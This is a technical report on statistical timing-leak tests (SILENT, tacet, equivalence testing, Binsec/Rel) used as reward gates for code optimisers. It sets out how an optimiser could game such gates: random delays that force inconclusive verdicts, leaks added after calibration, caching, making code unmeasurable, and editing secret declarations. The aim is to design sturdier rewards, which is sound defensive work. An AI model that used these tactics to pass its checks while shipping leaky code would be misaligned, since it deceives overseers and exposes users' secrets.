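Like dudect, RTLF will eventually report even a one-cycle leak, or a one-cycle bias in the equipment, if it has enough data. In SILENT, the tester first sets a negligible-leak threshold, Δ, the largest timing difference to tolerate. The tool then compares a chosen set of quantiles, a general term for cut points such as the deciles. If *q*ₖ(X) and *q*ₖ(Y) are the *k*-th quantiles of the two classes, the hypotheses are

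H₀: the largest |*q*ₖ(X) − *q*ₖ(Y)| is at most Δ;
H₁: the largest |*q*ₖ(X) − *q*ₖ(Y)| is greater than Δ.

SILENT keeps H₀, the null hypothesis, unless the data contradict it. Its test statistic is

*Q* = the largest value, over all *k*, of (|observed difference at quantile *k*| − Δ) / *σ*ₖ

where *σ*ₖ is the standard error of the difference at that quantile. With Δ at 5 cycles, a difference of 20 cycles with a standard error of 4 gives 3.75. A difference of 25 cycles with a standard error of 10 gives only 2, because it is less certain to exceed the threshold.

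SILENT uses a block bootstrap to calculate both the standard errors and the cut-off. It estimates how many successive measurements influence one another, then draws blocks of that length instead of single measurements, so that each new sample keeps the dependence in the original. It also keeps the two classes aligned within each block. For each new sample, it computes how far the difference at each quantile has moved from the observed one, divides by the standard error and records the largest result. If α is 10%, the cut-off is the value that the top 10% of these results exceed. SILENT returns "Violation" if *Q* is above the cut-off and "No Violation" otherwise.

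Dunsche and colleagues prove that, as the number of measurements grows, the false-positive rate is at most α for any difference up to Δ, and the detection rate for larger differences approaches 100%. The proof assumes that outside events do not change the machine's behaviour during the test, which may not be true on a cluster where other jobs start and stop.

Running an ordinary test for any difference and then ignoring detections smaller than Δ loses the error guarantee. Suppose the true difference is exactly 10 cycles, Δ is 10 and the standard error is 2.8 cycles. The ordinary test almost always finds the difference, since it is 3.5 standard errors from zero. The estimate exceeds 10 about half the time, so the two-step rule reports a violation in about 50% of runs, even if the tester chose an α of 10%. More data doesn't help, because the estimates remain centred on 10. The correct rule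 subtracts Δ before allowing for uncertainty. With an α of 10%, it reports a violation only if the estimate exceeds Δ by 1.28 standard errors, which here means an estimate above 13.6. If the true difference is a tolerable 8 cycles, the two-step rule raises a false alarm in 24% of runs and the correct rule in 2%.

Testers can also ask SILENT how many measurements they need. From a small pilot sample, it estimates the noise σ and computes

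*n* = ((*z*ₚ + *z*₁₋α) × σ / (μ − Δ))²

where μ is the size of leak that the tester wants to find, *p* is the desired detection rate, and the *z* terms are points on the normal curve (both are 1.28 when *p* is 90% and α is 10%). What matters is the distance between μ and Δ: finding a leak of 15 cycles with Δ at 10 takes as many measurements as finding one of 5 cycles with Δ at zero.

### The KyberSlash experiment

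Dunsche and colleagues tried these estimates on KyberSlash, the secret-dependent division in implementations of Kyber. They timed the vulnerable code on a Raspberry Pi with two inputs, one that should make the division slow and one that should make it fast, for a difference of about 20 cycles. SILENT used 300 pilot measurements to estimate the sample size for each combination of settings. The team then ran the test on 1,000 data sets of that size. They set α to 10% throughout and, in the cases below, aimed for a detection rate of 90%.

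| Case | Leak assumed for planning, μ | Tolerated difference, Δ | Estimated sample size | Data sets with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 cycles | 5 cycles | 1,826 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 20 cycles | 5 cycles | 785 | 68.9% |
| 3 | 25 cycles | 5 cycles | 441 | 44.2% |
| 5 | 20 cycles | 10 cycles | 1,683 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 50 cycles | 40 cycles | 1,738 | 11.0% |

Case 2 used the true size of the leak but still fell 21 percentage points short of its target. The paper attributes this to higher noise in some of the data sets than in the pilot sample, and recommends treating the estimate as a guideline. Case 1 reached its target because it planned for a smaller leak than the real one and therefore collected more than twice as much data. In another case with the settings of case 2, raising the target from 90% to 99% added only eight measurements to the estimate, although the formula implies that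 it should nearly double. Estimates were also too low for a web server with a deliberate leak. On one Internet connection, SILENT's estimate was 1,846 measurements, but the testers needed about 7,000.

The 11% in case 8 is the false-alarm rate, since a 20-cycle leak is well within a tolerance of 40 cycles. It is close to the permitted 10%, but for a leak that far below Δ, the rate should approach zero as data accumulate, and with 1,738 measurements it evidently had not. Someone who tolerates 40 cycles would accept KyberSlash in 89% of runs and reject it in the rest, even though it meets the stated standard.

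The low detection rates are the greater problem when the test result is used as a reward. A developer who misses the leak in case 2 can collect more data later, but a gate with the same settings gives a leaky candidate the full reward 31% of the time.

### Choosing Δ

Published estimates of the smallest exploitable timing difference vary by a factor of several hundred. Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, designed filters to reduce network noise and found that an attacker could measure differences of 15 to 100 microseconds across the Internet and 100 nanoseconds over a local network. The RTLF study used 100 nanoseconds, or 300 cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor, as its threshold for leaks that are likely exploitable from a local network.

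Kario argues that the figure is far too high. Kario's test server counts down from a number it receives, so each extra pass through the loop adds roughly one clock cycle. Over an ordinary gigabit network, Kario detected a difference of one pass with 1.6 million measurements. Without a network in between, 410,000 were enough. Across six network hops and about 5 kilometres, 284 million measurements revealed a difference of ten passes. Kario concludes that the limit depends on how many measurements the attacker can collect, not on noise or distance.

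The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Kario's server did almost nothing except count, and an attacker may never get 1.6 million timings from a device that limits requests or changes keys often. Still, the 100-nanosecond figure now looks outdated. The attacks in *Timeless Timing Attacks* detect differences of 100 nanoseconds across the Internet by comparing the order in which two simultaneous requests return, which cancels out most network noise. KyberSlash is a more direct objection, because attackers can use a difference of only about 20 cycles to reconstruct the entire private key. Dunsche and colleagues report that SILENT flags KyberSlash with a threshold based on Kario's results but not with one like Crosby's.

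Some tools come with preset values of Δ, such as tacet, whose presets for different attackers range from 0.4 nanoseconds to 50 microseconds. When the test result is used as a reward, the choice of Δ can also affect which leaks an optimiser introduces. A developer who sets Δ at 40 cycles will probably still remove a 20-cycle leak on noticing it, but an optimiser gets no reward for removing the leak and a higher reward for introducing it if the leaky version is faster.

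### Reversing the burden of proof

A "No Violation" result from SILENT can mean either that the code is safe or that the test was too weak to detect a leak, as can a dudect run that reaches its time limit. In the KyberSlash experiment, SILENT returned "No Violation" for 62% of data sets at a sample size of 359, and almost any program would get that result with only a handful of measurements. A gate that rewards "No Violation" therefore favours candidates that are hard to measure.

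To prevent this, the test has to start from the assumption that the candidate leaks and pay only when the data exclude it. If δ is the true difference, the hypotheses become

H₀: |δ| is at least Δ;
H₁: |δ| is less than Δ.

Statisticians call this an equivalence test and use it, for example, to check that a generic drug acts like the original. The standard method consists of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out that the first class is slower by Δ or more, and the other that it is faster by Δ or more. With an α of 5% for each, the candidate passes only if

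|estimated difference| + 1.645 × standard error < Δ.

Under the reversed rule, α limits the probability that a candidate with a leak of Δ or more passes. Dunsche and colleagues give this rule for a single mean and note that it cannot work when Δ is zero, because no finite amount of data can rule out every tiny difference. A tester who wants evidence of safety therefore has to tolerate leaks smaller than some positive Δ.

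Noise now makes it harder for the candidate to pass. In the dudect example of a 20-cycle leak, a random delay raised the standard error from 2.8 cycles to 6.3. The table gives the chance of passing, under the normal approximation, for an ordinary t-test with a threshold of 4.5 and an equivalence test with a Δ of 10 cycles.

| | Without delay | With random delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20-cycle leak, ordinary test | 0.5% | 91% |
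| 20-cycle leak, equivalence test | below 0.001% | 0% |
| No leak, ordinary test | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| No leak, equivalence test | 94% | 0% |

With the delay, 1.645 standard errors come to 10.4 cycles, which is more than Δ, so nothing can pass. An optimiser therefore gains nothing by adding the delay, and steadier timings improve its chance of passing. The effect of a time limit on testing also reverses, making a slow candidate less likely to pass.

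The cost falls on safe code that is naturally noisy. Some signature schemes, for example, repeat a step a random number of times, and their running time varies widely without revealing the key. Such code needs more measurements to pass. For a leak-free candidate to have a 90% chance, the number per class is about

*n* = 2 × (3.29 × σ/Δ)².

With σ at 200 cycles, this gives 8,700 measurements per class for a Δ of 10 cycles and 870,000 for a Δ of one cycle. If each call takes 1,000 cycles, the one-cycle test occupies a 3-gigahertz processor for about 0.6 seconds. With an RSA operation of about 5 milliseconds, the same number of calls takes two and a half hours, and longer operations usually vary more as well. A training run could use a Δ of one cycle for short routines but would have to accept a larger one, or test fewer candidates, for long ones.

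A test that compares only means can pass code that leaks. In one of the RTLF test cases, the first class always runs for the same time, while the second is much faster on half its calls and much slower on the other half. The means are equal, but an attacker could distinguish the classes from a few calls. The equivalence test should therefore cover many quantiles and require every one to pass. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because a candidate with a leak of Δ at one quantile has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and requiring the other quantiles to pass cannot raise that chance.

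SILENT's shortcuts for preserving statistical power also need to change. The tool drops quantiles whose variance is at least five times the average, since differences there are hard to detect. If a reward ignored those quantiles, a candidate could escape detection by leaking only in its slowest calls and making their timing erratic. In an equivalence test, a quantile that is too noisy to judge has to count as a failure. The tester also has to include quantiles beyond the ninth decile, because a slow path on one call in a hundred hardly moves any of the deciles.

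One existing method comes close to this standard. In *Side-channel leakage verification using statistical approach*, a talk about testing cryptographic libraries at Red Hat, Kario (2025) sets two conditions for declaring a leak absent: the sign test finds nothing at a level of 0.00001, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is narrower than one clock cycle. If the interval is wider, the tester collects more data, so noise delays approval rather than making it easier. The rule is slightly looser than an equivalence test because a narrow interval need not be centred on zero. If both conditions relied on the same normally distributed estimate, a candidate could pass with an estimated difference of just over one cycle. Kario reports hundreds of tests with this method, some with two billion measurements per class, and no false positives. The talk gives no rate for missed leaks,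 which is the figure a reward depends on.

### Repeated attempts

An equivalence test does not remove the problem of repeated attempts, and the KyberSlash results give a measured error rate with which to gauge it. At the 68.9% detection rate of case 2, if the optimiser submits a leaky candidate five times, or submits five variants with the same leak, and the measurements are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

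1 − 0.689⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Even at the 92.4% detection rate of case 1, at least one of five leaky attempts passes with probability 33%, and at least one of twenty with probability 79%. With an equivalence test at the 5% level and a leak of exactly Δ, at least one of five attempts passes with probability up to 23%, and at least one of a hundred almost certainly does. Larger leaks pass less often, so the leaks that get through after repeated attempts are mainly those close to Δ.

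How much this matters depends on how the optimiser uses the reward. In an evolutionary search, a single lucky pass can let a leaky program survive and produce descendants. Reinforcement learning responds more to the average reward. A leaky candidate with a speed-up of 2.0 and a pass rate of 31.1% earns 0.62 on average, while a safe one with a speed-up of 1.2 and a pass rate of 90% earns 1.08, so training would mostly favour the safe one. The leaky candidate would overtake it at a speed-up of about 3.5. An early exit that cuts a loop from 16 iterations to one could exceed that speed-up.

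Retesting is the simplest remedy. The tester measures each winning candidate again and rewards it only if it passes a second time. The second test needs new data because the candidate won partly through luck in the first set. With two independent tests at a detection rate of 68.9%, a leaky candidate passes both with probability 9.7%, and at least one of five such candidates does so with probability 40%. A safe candidate that passes each test 90% of the time passes both 81% of the time. Only winners reach the second test, so the tester can take many more measurements there.

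Retesting only at the end of a search requires fewer tests but is riskier. By then, the whole population may descend from one leaky program, so if the final candidate fails, there may be no safe version to fall back on. If the search then continues using the retest result, the retest becomes part of the gate, and the tester has to count those attempts too.

If the test presumes a leak until the measurements show otherwise, a stricter α requires only a moderate increase in measurements. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the tester can divide α by 1,000, to 0.005% per attempt. In the example with a Δ of 10 cycles, this raises the number of measurements per class from 8,700 to about 24,500, less than three times as many. The calculation relies on the tail of the normal curve, which real timings may not follow. A bootstrap also needs far more than its usual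 1,000 or 10,000 resamples to set such an extreme cut-off, so the analysis takes correspondingly longer. In SILENT's original direction, lowering α instead reduces false alarms but lets more leaky candidates through.

The tester can also limit attempts, for instance by storing the verdict for each compiled program and returning it whenever the same program is resubmitted. This stops an optimiser from submitting identical code until it passes. The optimiser can still make trivial changes that produce a different binary with the same leak, and a safe candidate that fails by chance is not retested. A training run that generates thousands of candidates needs those attempts to learn, so a stricter level suits it better than a low limit on attempts.

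None of these remedies corrects an error that repeats in every test. If the test inputs never trigger the leak, or the harness always masks it, the attempts are not independent, and fresh data from the same setup will give the same wrong result.

### Leaks below Δ

A gate that uses Δ does little to discourage leaks smaller than Δ. Suppose Δ is 10 cycles and a secret-dependent shortcut saves time but leaks a timing difference of only 8 cycles. The optimiser can keep the shortcut and earn the speed reward with little risk of failing the gate. The reward favours a version without the shortcut only if that version is at least as fast.

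Small leaks can add up over repeated calls. Suppose a routine leaks 8 cycles per call, which is below Δ, so it correctly passes its own test. A server then calls it 1,000 times with the same secret while answering one request. If each call shifts the time in the same direction, the response time differs by 8,000 cycles. If the attacker's measurements have a standard deviation of 10,000 cycles per request, reaching a t-value of 5 takes about 80 requests per class with the 8,000-cycle difference, compared with about 78 million with an 8-cycle difference.

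The same can happen across routines. If an optimiser rewrites ten functions and the tester checks each one separately, each may leak almost Δ, for a combined leak of almost ten times Δ. Dividing Δ by ten for each function would prevent this but takes a hundred times as many measurements, because the number needed grows with 1/Δ². Testing the complete operation that an attacker can time, with Δ set for that operation, avoids the need to divide Δ. But complete operations are slower and noisier, so the tester can check fewer candidates in the same time.

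## tacet: scoring a test that may give no verdict

An engineer who follows Kario's method can keep collecting data until the result is clear, but a training run has to score each candidate by a deadline, when some tests will still be undecided. tacet, a Rust library, estimates the probability that code leaks by more than a chosen amount. It returns Pass or Fail, or, if the test is undecided, Inconclusive or Unmeasurable. Rust Digger's index page for the package, *tacet* (2026), lists Agustín Covarrubias as the package's author and dates version 0.2.0 to January 2026.

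### From a probability to four outcomes

Like RTLF, tacet compares nine deciles of the running times of two input classes, and like SILENT, it estimates the noise with a block bootstrap. It then uses Bayesian inference to update an initial probability as data arrive. In version 0.3.2, tacet starts by default with a 75% probability that the code does not leak. It calibrates on 5,000 measurements, then adds batches of 1,000 and recalculates the probability that the timing difference exceeds Δ. It returns Pass if this probability is below 5% and Fail if it is above 95%.

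Four presets set Δ for different attackers. In version 0.4.2, tacet uses 0.4 nanoseconds for an attacker on the same hardware, 2 nanoseconds for post-quantum cryptography, 100 nanoseconds for a local network and 50 microseconds for the Internet. A fifth preset, for research, sets Δ to zero and returns a description of the timings instead of a verdict. In version 0.3.3, tacet used 0.6 nanoseconds for shared hardware and had no post-quantum preset. Upgrading the library during a training run could therefore change the reward by accident. A tester can prevent this by pinning the version or setting Δ directly.

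The post-quantum preset corresponds to 10 cycles at 5 gigahertz, the same as Δ in the earlier equivalence-test example. The table applies this preset to the 20-cycle leak and the random delay from the dudect example, with 10,000 measurements per class. The table assumes normally distributed timings, a comparison of means and no initial preference for either conclusion.

| Candidate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
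|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, no delay | 94% | 6% | below 0.1% |
| No leak, random delay | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 20-cycle leak, no delay | below 0.1% | 3% | 97% |
| 20-cycle leak, random delay | 0% | 53% | 47% |

Under these assumptions, a candidate gets a Pass exactly when it passes the equivalence test, so adding the delay cannot produce a Pass. However, the delay changes the leaky candidate's verdict from Fail to Inconclusive more than half the time. Whether it is worth adding depends on the reward for Inconclusive.

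More data would expose this leak. At the default limit of 1,000,000 measurements per class, the delay would have to average about 7,700 cycles to have the same effect, which would cancel the speed gain on most short functions. But slow operations reach the default 60-second time limit first. If an RSA operation takes 5 milliseconds, the test can make only about 6,000 measurements per class in that time.

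### How far to trust the probability

The developer of tacet claims in the README that it converges to the correct answer as data accumulate and works in automated testing without tuning. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation. Geimer and colleagues' classification of 34 detection tools predates the library.

One set of tacet's accuracy tests adds known delays to a two-microsecond operation and checks whether the stated probabilities match how often a leak was present. In version 0.4.2, the tests allow a deviation of up to 25 percentage points in any one probability range, and they also limit the average error. About 30% of results with a stated probability near 5% could therefore come from leaky code without breaking the 25-point limit. These figures are tolerances, not measured error rates.

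The stated probability of a leak also depends on how common leaks are among the candidates. With a 25% initial probability, the odds of a leak are 1 to 3. A result of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the data have reduced the odds by a factor of about 6.3. The same data leave a 14% probability of a leak if half the optimiser's candidates leak, and 39% if four in five do. Each Pass is therefore less trustworthy when the optimiser has learned to produce leaky shortcuts.

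### Reasons for an inconclusive result

tacet gives seven reasons for returning Inconclusive. The time and sample limits in the table are the defaults of version 0.3.2, and the other limits come from version 0.4.2.

| Reason | Condition |
|---|---|
| Data too noisy | More than half of the initial uncertainty (measured as variance) remains |
| Not learning | Five batches in a row have hardly changed the estimate |
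| Would take too long | The projected time is more than ten times the budget |
| Time budget exceeded | 60 seconds have passed |
| Sample budget exceeded | The run has reached 1,000,000 measurements per class |
| Conditions changed | The spread, the average or the correlation between successive timings has shifted since calibration |
| Threshold elevated | The machine cannot resolve differences as small as the requested Δ |

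When tacet raises the threshold, it tests for a larger timing difference than the tester requested. If the tester sets Δ to 2 nanoseconds but the machine can't resolve differences smaller than 8, tacet still returns a Fail when it has evidence of a leak above 8 nanoseconds. Evidence that the leak is below 8 does not justify a Pass, because the leak could still exceed 2.

A candidate with steady timings can also get Inconclusive if its leak is close to Δ. In the developer's tests, the reported probability should be about 50% when the added delay equals the threshold. More data may not resolve this, because the estimate stays centred on the threshold.

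Version 0.4.2 of tacet checks data quality before the leak probability, although the comment at the top of the file describes the opposite order. A candidate with a 99% leak probability can therefore end as Inconclusive. This order is sensible for a developer, since a change in clock speed can produce a false alarm, but it can also let a leaky candidate avoid Fail.

The check for changed conditions looks easiest to exploit. tacet compares the candidate's timings during calibration with its timings over the whole run, and stops if the variance has more than doubled or fallen by more than half. A candidate could count its calls and, once calibration is over, add the rare, long delay from the dudect example. This delay hardly moves the deciles but would raise the variance towards five times its earlier level. A large leak would probably produce a Fail before the variance doubled, but a smaller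 one takes longer to confirm and could end as Inconclusive. This follows from the code, but nobody appears to have reported an optimiser doing it.

### How the library's own tests treat unreliable results

Developers using tacet can choose how to treat an inconclusive result. Version 0.4.2 has a strict check that rejects everything except Pass and a lenient one that rejects only Fail. A third check, for code the developer knows is leaky, counts Inconclusive as a detection if the leak probability is at least 90%.

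tacet also classes results as reliable or unreliable. Inconclusive and Unmeasurable always count as unreliable. A Pass or Fail from very noisy data counts as reliable only if the leak probability is below 1% or above 99%. By default, the library skips a test with an unreliable result, and developers have to choose the stricter policy if they want the test to fail. The example in the README stops the program only on Fail and does nothing on Inconclusive or Unmeasurable. A reward function copied from that example would pay the full speed reward for a missing verdict.

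tacet counts an inconclusive run as a run without a detection when its developer measures the library's error rates. If 100 runs on safe code gave 4 Fails and 96 Inconclusives, the false-positive rate would be 4%, although no run had passed the code. The same convention lowers the measured detection rate on leaky code. Neither figure shows how often leaky code gets a Pass, which is the rate that matters for a gate, but the test reports list Passes separately. The error rates leave out unmeasurable runs, and the project skips the accuracy test if more than 20% of runs are unmeasurable or fewer than 90% end in a Pass, Fail or Inconclusive.

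### What each payment encourages

The comparison is easier if the reward is the speed gain, the percentage by which a candidate is faster than the reference code. Returning the reference code unchanged then earns zero. In this invented example, Fail subtracts 10 points, a safe candidate is 10% faster than the reference, and a leaky one is 20% faster after counting any delay.

| Payment for Inconclusive | Safe candidate, Pass | Safe candidate, Inconclusive | Leaky candidate, Inconclusive |
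|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Pass | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Half the speed gain | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Dropped from the batch | 10 | none | none |
| Same as the reference | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Same as Fail | 10 | −10 | −10 |

If Inconclusive receives the same reward as Pass, the leaky candidate scores twice as high as the safe one, and the optimiser is rewarded for any noise that keeps the leaky candidate from failing.

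If an inconclusive result receives half the reward, the leaky candidate still scores as much as the safe one that passed, and any leaky shortcut with more than twice the speed gain of the best safe version scores more. This depends on how the reward is scaled. If the reward is the speed-up ratio, the leaky candidate gets half of 1.2, or 0.6, which is less than the 1.0 for the unchanged reference. It scores higher than the reference only if it is more than twice as fast, as an early exit easily can be.

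Multiplying the speed gain by the estimated probability that the code is safe would also reward noise. A candidate that makes the test uninformative keeps its initial 75% estimated probability of being safe. The leaky version therefore earns 15 points, more than the safe version could earn even if it were certain to get a Pass.

Dropping inconclusive candidates from the batch gives them no reward, but it also spares them the penalty for failing. For example, a GRPO group might have three safe candidates that score 0, 5 and 10 and a leaky one that fails and scores −10. The leaky candidate's advantage is −1.52, so training makes it less likely. If its result is Inconclusive and the tester drops it, training no longer directly makes it less likely. Dropping it also raises the group's average, and the advantage of the safe candidate that scored 0 falls from −0.17 to −1.22. In an evolutionary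 search, a dropped candidate has no descendants, so dropping it works much like rejecting it.

Treating Inconclusive as Fail is hard to exploit, because hiding a leak brings the same penalty as exposing one, but it also penalises safe code. If a busy machine makes 60% of a safe candidate's tests inconclusive and the candidate passes the rest, it earns an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 points. The optimiser would score higher by returning the reference code and giving up a real improvement. If Inconclusive scored zero, the same candidate would average 4 points.

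### No more than the reference

An optimiser can always return the reference code unchanged. Call the reward for doing so *R*₀ and the payment for an inconclusive result *r*. If a leaky candidate can make every test inconclusive, it earns *r* each time. It therefore beats the reference whenever *r* is greater than *R*₀, however large the leak. To remove this incentive, the tester needs

*r* ≤ *R*₀.

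If the reward is the speed gain, *R*₀ is zero, so an inconclusive candidate should receive zero or less. This rule is based on reasoning about incentives rather than results from a training run, and it depends on several assumptions. The reference code must be acceptably safe, or it is a poor fallback. It must also receive *R*₀ reliably, for example because the tester examined it thoroughly beforehand and does not withdraw the reward after one noisy run. The candidate must not be able to receive other rewards, such as a novelty bonus, while its leak result is inconclusive.

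The rule also assumes that a candidate which is usually inconclusive never passes by luck. If it passes with probability *p*, is inconclusive with probability *u* and never fails, its average reward is *p* × *g* + *u* × *r*, where *g* is its speed gain. To keep this at or below zero, the tester needs

*r* ≤ −(*p*/*u*) × *g*.

Suppose a leaky candidate is 60% faster, passes 5% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive. An inconclusive result must then score about −3.2 points to stop the candidate from beating the unchanged reference on average. If the candidate sometimes failed, a penalty for Fail would allow a slightly higher score for inconclusive results, but enough noise can make failures rare. A small deduction for inconclusive results also breaks the tie between an inconclusive candidate and the reference. At −3.2 points, a safe candidate with a 10% gain still beats the reference on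 average if it passes at least a quarter of its tests and the rest are inconclusive.

GRPO breaks the rule in another way, because it compares each candidate with its group instead of with the reference. If three candidates fail and get −10 while a fourth is inconclusive and gets zero, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73. Training then reinforces it, although its reward is no higher than the reference's. Subtracting *R*₀ instead of the group's average gives the fourth candidate an advantage of zero. Failures then have negative advantages and safe speed gains have positive ones, whatever else is in the group. However, updates usually vary more from batch to batch without the group average.

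The tester needs a separate rule for choosing the final program. A candidate with an inconclusive result may be worth keeping in the search, but it should not replace the reference code until it has passed.

### Timing the reference alongside the candidate

The rule treats a noisy machine and a noisy candidate alike, so safe candidates still lose rewards when the machine happens to be noisy. tacet cannot distinguish the two causes using only the candidate's timings. If the tester also times the reference code on the same machine, noise from the machine should affect both programs.

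The reference and the candidate should run in short blocks, interleaved in random order, on the same processor core, with the same inputs and the same number of measurements. If the tester measured the reference an hour earlier, the result would be weak evidence of the machine's state during the candidate's test.

| Reference | Candidate | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass or Fail | None to find | Use the candidate's result |
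| Inconclusive | Inconclusive | The machine | Run both again |
| Pass | Inconclusive | The candidate | Give no speed reward |
| Inconclusive | Pass or Fail | Chance, or a noisy reference | Confirm with a second run |
| Fail | Any | The test setup, if the reference is safe | Stop and repair the setup |

These causes are likely but not certain. In the first table of this section, a safe candidate with no delay was inconclusive 6% of the time. If the reference has the same rate and the two results are independent, both are inconclusive by chance in only 0.36% of pairs, so when both are inconclusive, the cause is usually a disturbance of the machine. The candidate alone is inconclusive by chance in 5.6% of pairs, so some safe candidates will lose their reward.

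Safe code that is naturally noisier than the reference would lose its speed reward even on a quiet machine. The tester can give such code a larger budget, but should set it before seeing the result.

A candidate could also disturb the reference. If both run in one process, the candidate might fill the cache or leave a background task running, making both results inconclusive. Running them as separate processes and ending the candidate's process after each block prevents the easiest ways of doing this. The tester can also check whether the reference's results are inconclusive more often when it is tested alongside particular candidates.

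Timing one reference for each candidate doubles the measurement time. Alternating one reference with four candidates adds only 25%, but a candidate that disturbs the machine could then affect the other three.

### Retries under a fixed budget

A rerun is fair to safe code after a disturbance, but rerunning until a verdict appears helps leaky code. Suppose a leaky candidate passes 2% of the time, fails 8% of the time and is inconclusive otherwise. If the tester starts afresh after every inconclusive result, the probability that the candidate eventually passes is

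0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20%.

The retries have made a false pass ten times as likely. With a limit of three attempts, the probability is still 5.4%.

The tester can keep the earlier data and add the new measurements to them, so that a leak clearly larger than Δ becomes harder to hide with each extension. If the machine's conditions change, the old and new measurements may not be comparable. The tester should then discard the disturbed blocks for both programs and count them against the budget, so that causing a disturbance does not earn extra attempts.

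The simplest arrangement is to give each candidate a fixed number of measurements and decide once at the end. tacet normally checks for a verdict after each batch, which saves time on clear cases but gives a leaky candidate many chances to fall briefly below the 5% cut-off. If the result is still inconclusive after all the measurements, the candidate's reward is no higher than the reference's.

When tacet predicts that a test will take too long, it also estimates how many measurements a verdict would need. A tester can use this estimate to decide which candidates should get a share of a reserve budget. Candidates that need ten times the available data should get the reference reward immediately.

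### Operations too fast to time

tacet returns Unmeasurable when an operation finishes too quickly for the machine's timer. Unlike Inconclusive, this result has no leak probability. An optimiser that makes code faster can reach this outcome without adding any noise. If the shortest measurable operation takes 200 nanoseconds, a rewrite that cuts a function from 300 nanoseconds to 150 also makes it untestable. A reward that skips the leak test for such functions would pay for every speed gain beyond that point without checking it. Unmeasurable should therefore pay no more than the reference, just like Inconclusive.

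The usual remedy is to time several calls together and divide by their number. Version 0.3.2 of tacet does this automatically and aims for a resolution of 10 nanoseconds per call. Some ARM processors have timers that advance only every 40 nanoseconds or so, and on these a sample needs about four calls. If every call in the batch uses the same input, a leak on each call accumulates, so a difference of 2 cycles per call becomes 200 cycles over 100 calls, while the timer's rounding error stays the same.

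Batching can hide other leaks. Suppose a secret-dependent memory access adds 50 cycles to the first call in a batch of 100, but none to the other 99 because the data are already in the cache. The average difference is 0.5 cycles per call, well below a Δ of 10 cycles, but an attacker who times a single call from a cold cache can see all 50. A candidate could also save its last answer and return it whenever the input repeats. Only the first call in each batch would then compute the answer, and the candidate would look faster and less leaky than it is.

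The tester can reduce this problem by varying the batch size, clearing saved state between batches and timing some single calls on a machine with a finer timer. The developer's checks of the stated probabilities do not cover batching, because their two-microsecond base operation is long enough for tacet to time one call per sample. A tester who relies on batching should repeat those checks with known leaks of both kinds, including one that appears only on the first call.

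### When too many rewards are missing

If all inconclusive candidates get the same reward, a group in which every result is inconclusive provides no learning signal for GRPO. With independent results and four candidates per group, this happens in 6% of groups if half of all tests are inconclusive, and in 66% if nine in ten are. Results on a shared machine are rarely independent, so one disturbance can make every result inconclusive in several groups at once.

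Inconclusive results also add errors to the groups that remain. Suppose two safe candidates are 20% and 5% faster than the reference, and each has a 50% chance of an inconclusive result, which gives a reward of zero. The faster candidate gets the higher reward in half the comparisons, the slower one does in a quarter, and they tie in the rest. Training still tends towards the faster program, but it needs more groups.

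It is better to measure speed and correctness first and run the leak test only on candidates that could earn a speed reward than to lower the standard for Pass, which would restore the rewards but let more leaks through. If 60% of candidates are wrong or no faster than the reference, each of the others can have 2.5 times as many measurements without increasing the total, which reduces the standard error by 37%. The tester can also generate fewer candidates per group, but would then explore fewer rewrites.

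The share of inconclusive results is worth tracking separately for candidates and their paired references. If both shares rise, the machines have probably become noisier. If only the candidates' share rises during training, the optimiser may be learning to avoid verdicts, and the tester should examine those candidates before continuing.

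## Formal verifiers with a time limit: constant-time checkers and LLM-VeriOpt

Every test described so far measures running times, so noise can hide a leak. A formal verifier analyses the program's instructions instead. If the verifier is sound and its model covers the leak, it cannot prove a leaky candidate constant-time, however often the optimiser submits it. But some programs take far longer to analyse than others, so a training run needs a time limit. If the reward for a timeout is too high, the optimiser can increase its reward by producing code that the verifier cannot finish analysing.

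### Comparing two runs

*Binsec/Rel* (Daniel, Bardin and Rezk, 2019) describes a constant-time verifier for compiled x86 and ARM programs. It uses symbols instead of actual values to represent two runs with the same public input but different secrets. At each branch and memory access, it uses an SMT solver to check whether the two runs could differ. The solver looks for values that satisfy a logical formula, or shows that none exist.

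In the early-exit comparison from the start of this report, call the secret token *s* in one run and *s′* in the other, and let both runs receive the same guess *g*. The first branch tests whether the first bytes match, so the verifier looks for values with

*s*₀ = *g*₀ and *s′*₀ ≠ *g*₀.

The solver immediately finds such values, for example *g*₀ = 0, *s*₀ = 0 and *s′*₀ = 1. With these values, one run continues the loop while the other returns. They are a counterexample, and a developer can run the program on them to confirm the leak.

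In the safe version, the branches inside the loop depend only on the counter. But the last line branches on whether any byte differed, which depends on the secret, so a strict verifier would reject this version too. The caller learns that result anyway, so the tester can declare it public. *These results must be false*, a usability study by Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, covers six constant-time tools, several of which accept such declarations.

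The optimiser must not be able to edit these declarations, because a candidate that declared the whole token public would get a proof and still leak. Binsec/Rel treats all memory as public unless the tester marks it as secret, for example by its distance from the stack pointer. If a candidate stored the token elsewhere on the stack, the mark would cover the wrong bytes. It is safer for the tester's own code to create the secret and pass its address to the candidate.

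The simplest way to compare two runs is to write out both in full, but this doubles the size of the formula. Binsec/Rel keeps only one copy of any value that must be equal in both runs, such as the guess, and needs no solver query for a branch that depends on such a value. This is hard with machine code, where public and secret data share one large memory. Binsec/Rel therefore tracks what the program last stored at each address, and can often determine without the solver that a value it reads back is public.

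Daniel and colleagues compared three methods on 338 programs, of which 296 were constant-time and 42 leaked. The time limit was one hour per program.

| Method | Proved constant-time | Leak found | No verdict | Timeouts | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full copies | 282 | 41 | 15 | 15 | 3.9 |
| Shared values, without memory tracking | 283 | 42 | 13 | 14 | 5.4 |
| Binsec/Rel | 296 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3,861 |

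The second method timed out on one more program than it left without a verdict, evidently because it had already found a leak in one program when the hour ran out. A counterexample proves a leak even if the rest of the program is unexplored, so a reward function should check for one before it treats a run as a timeout.

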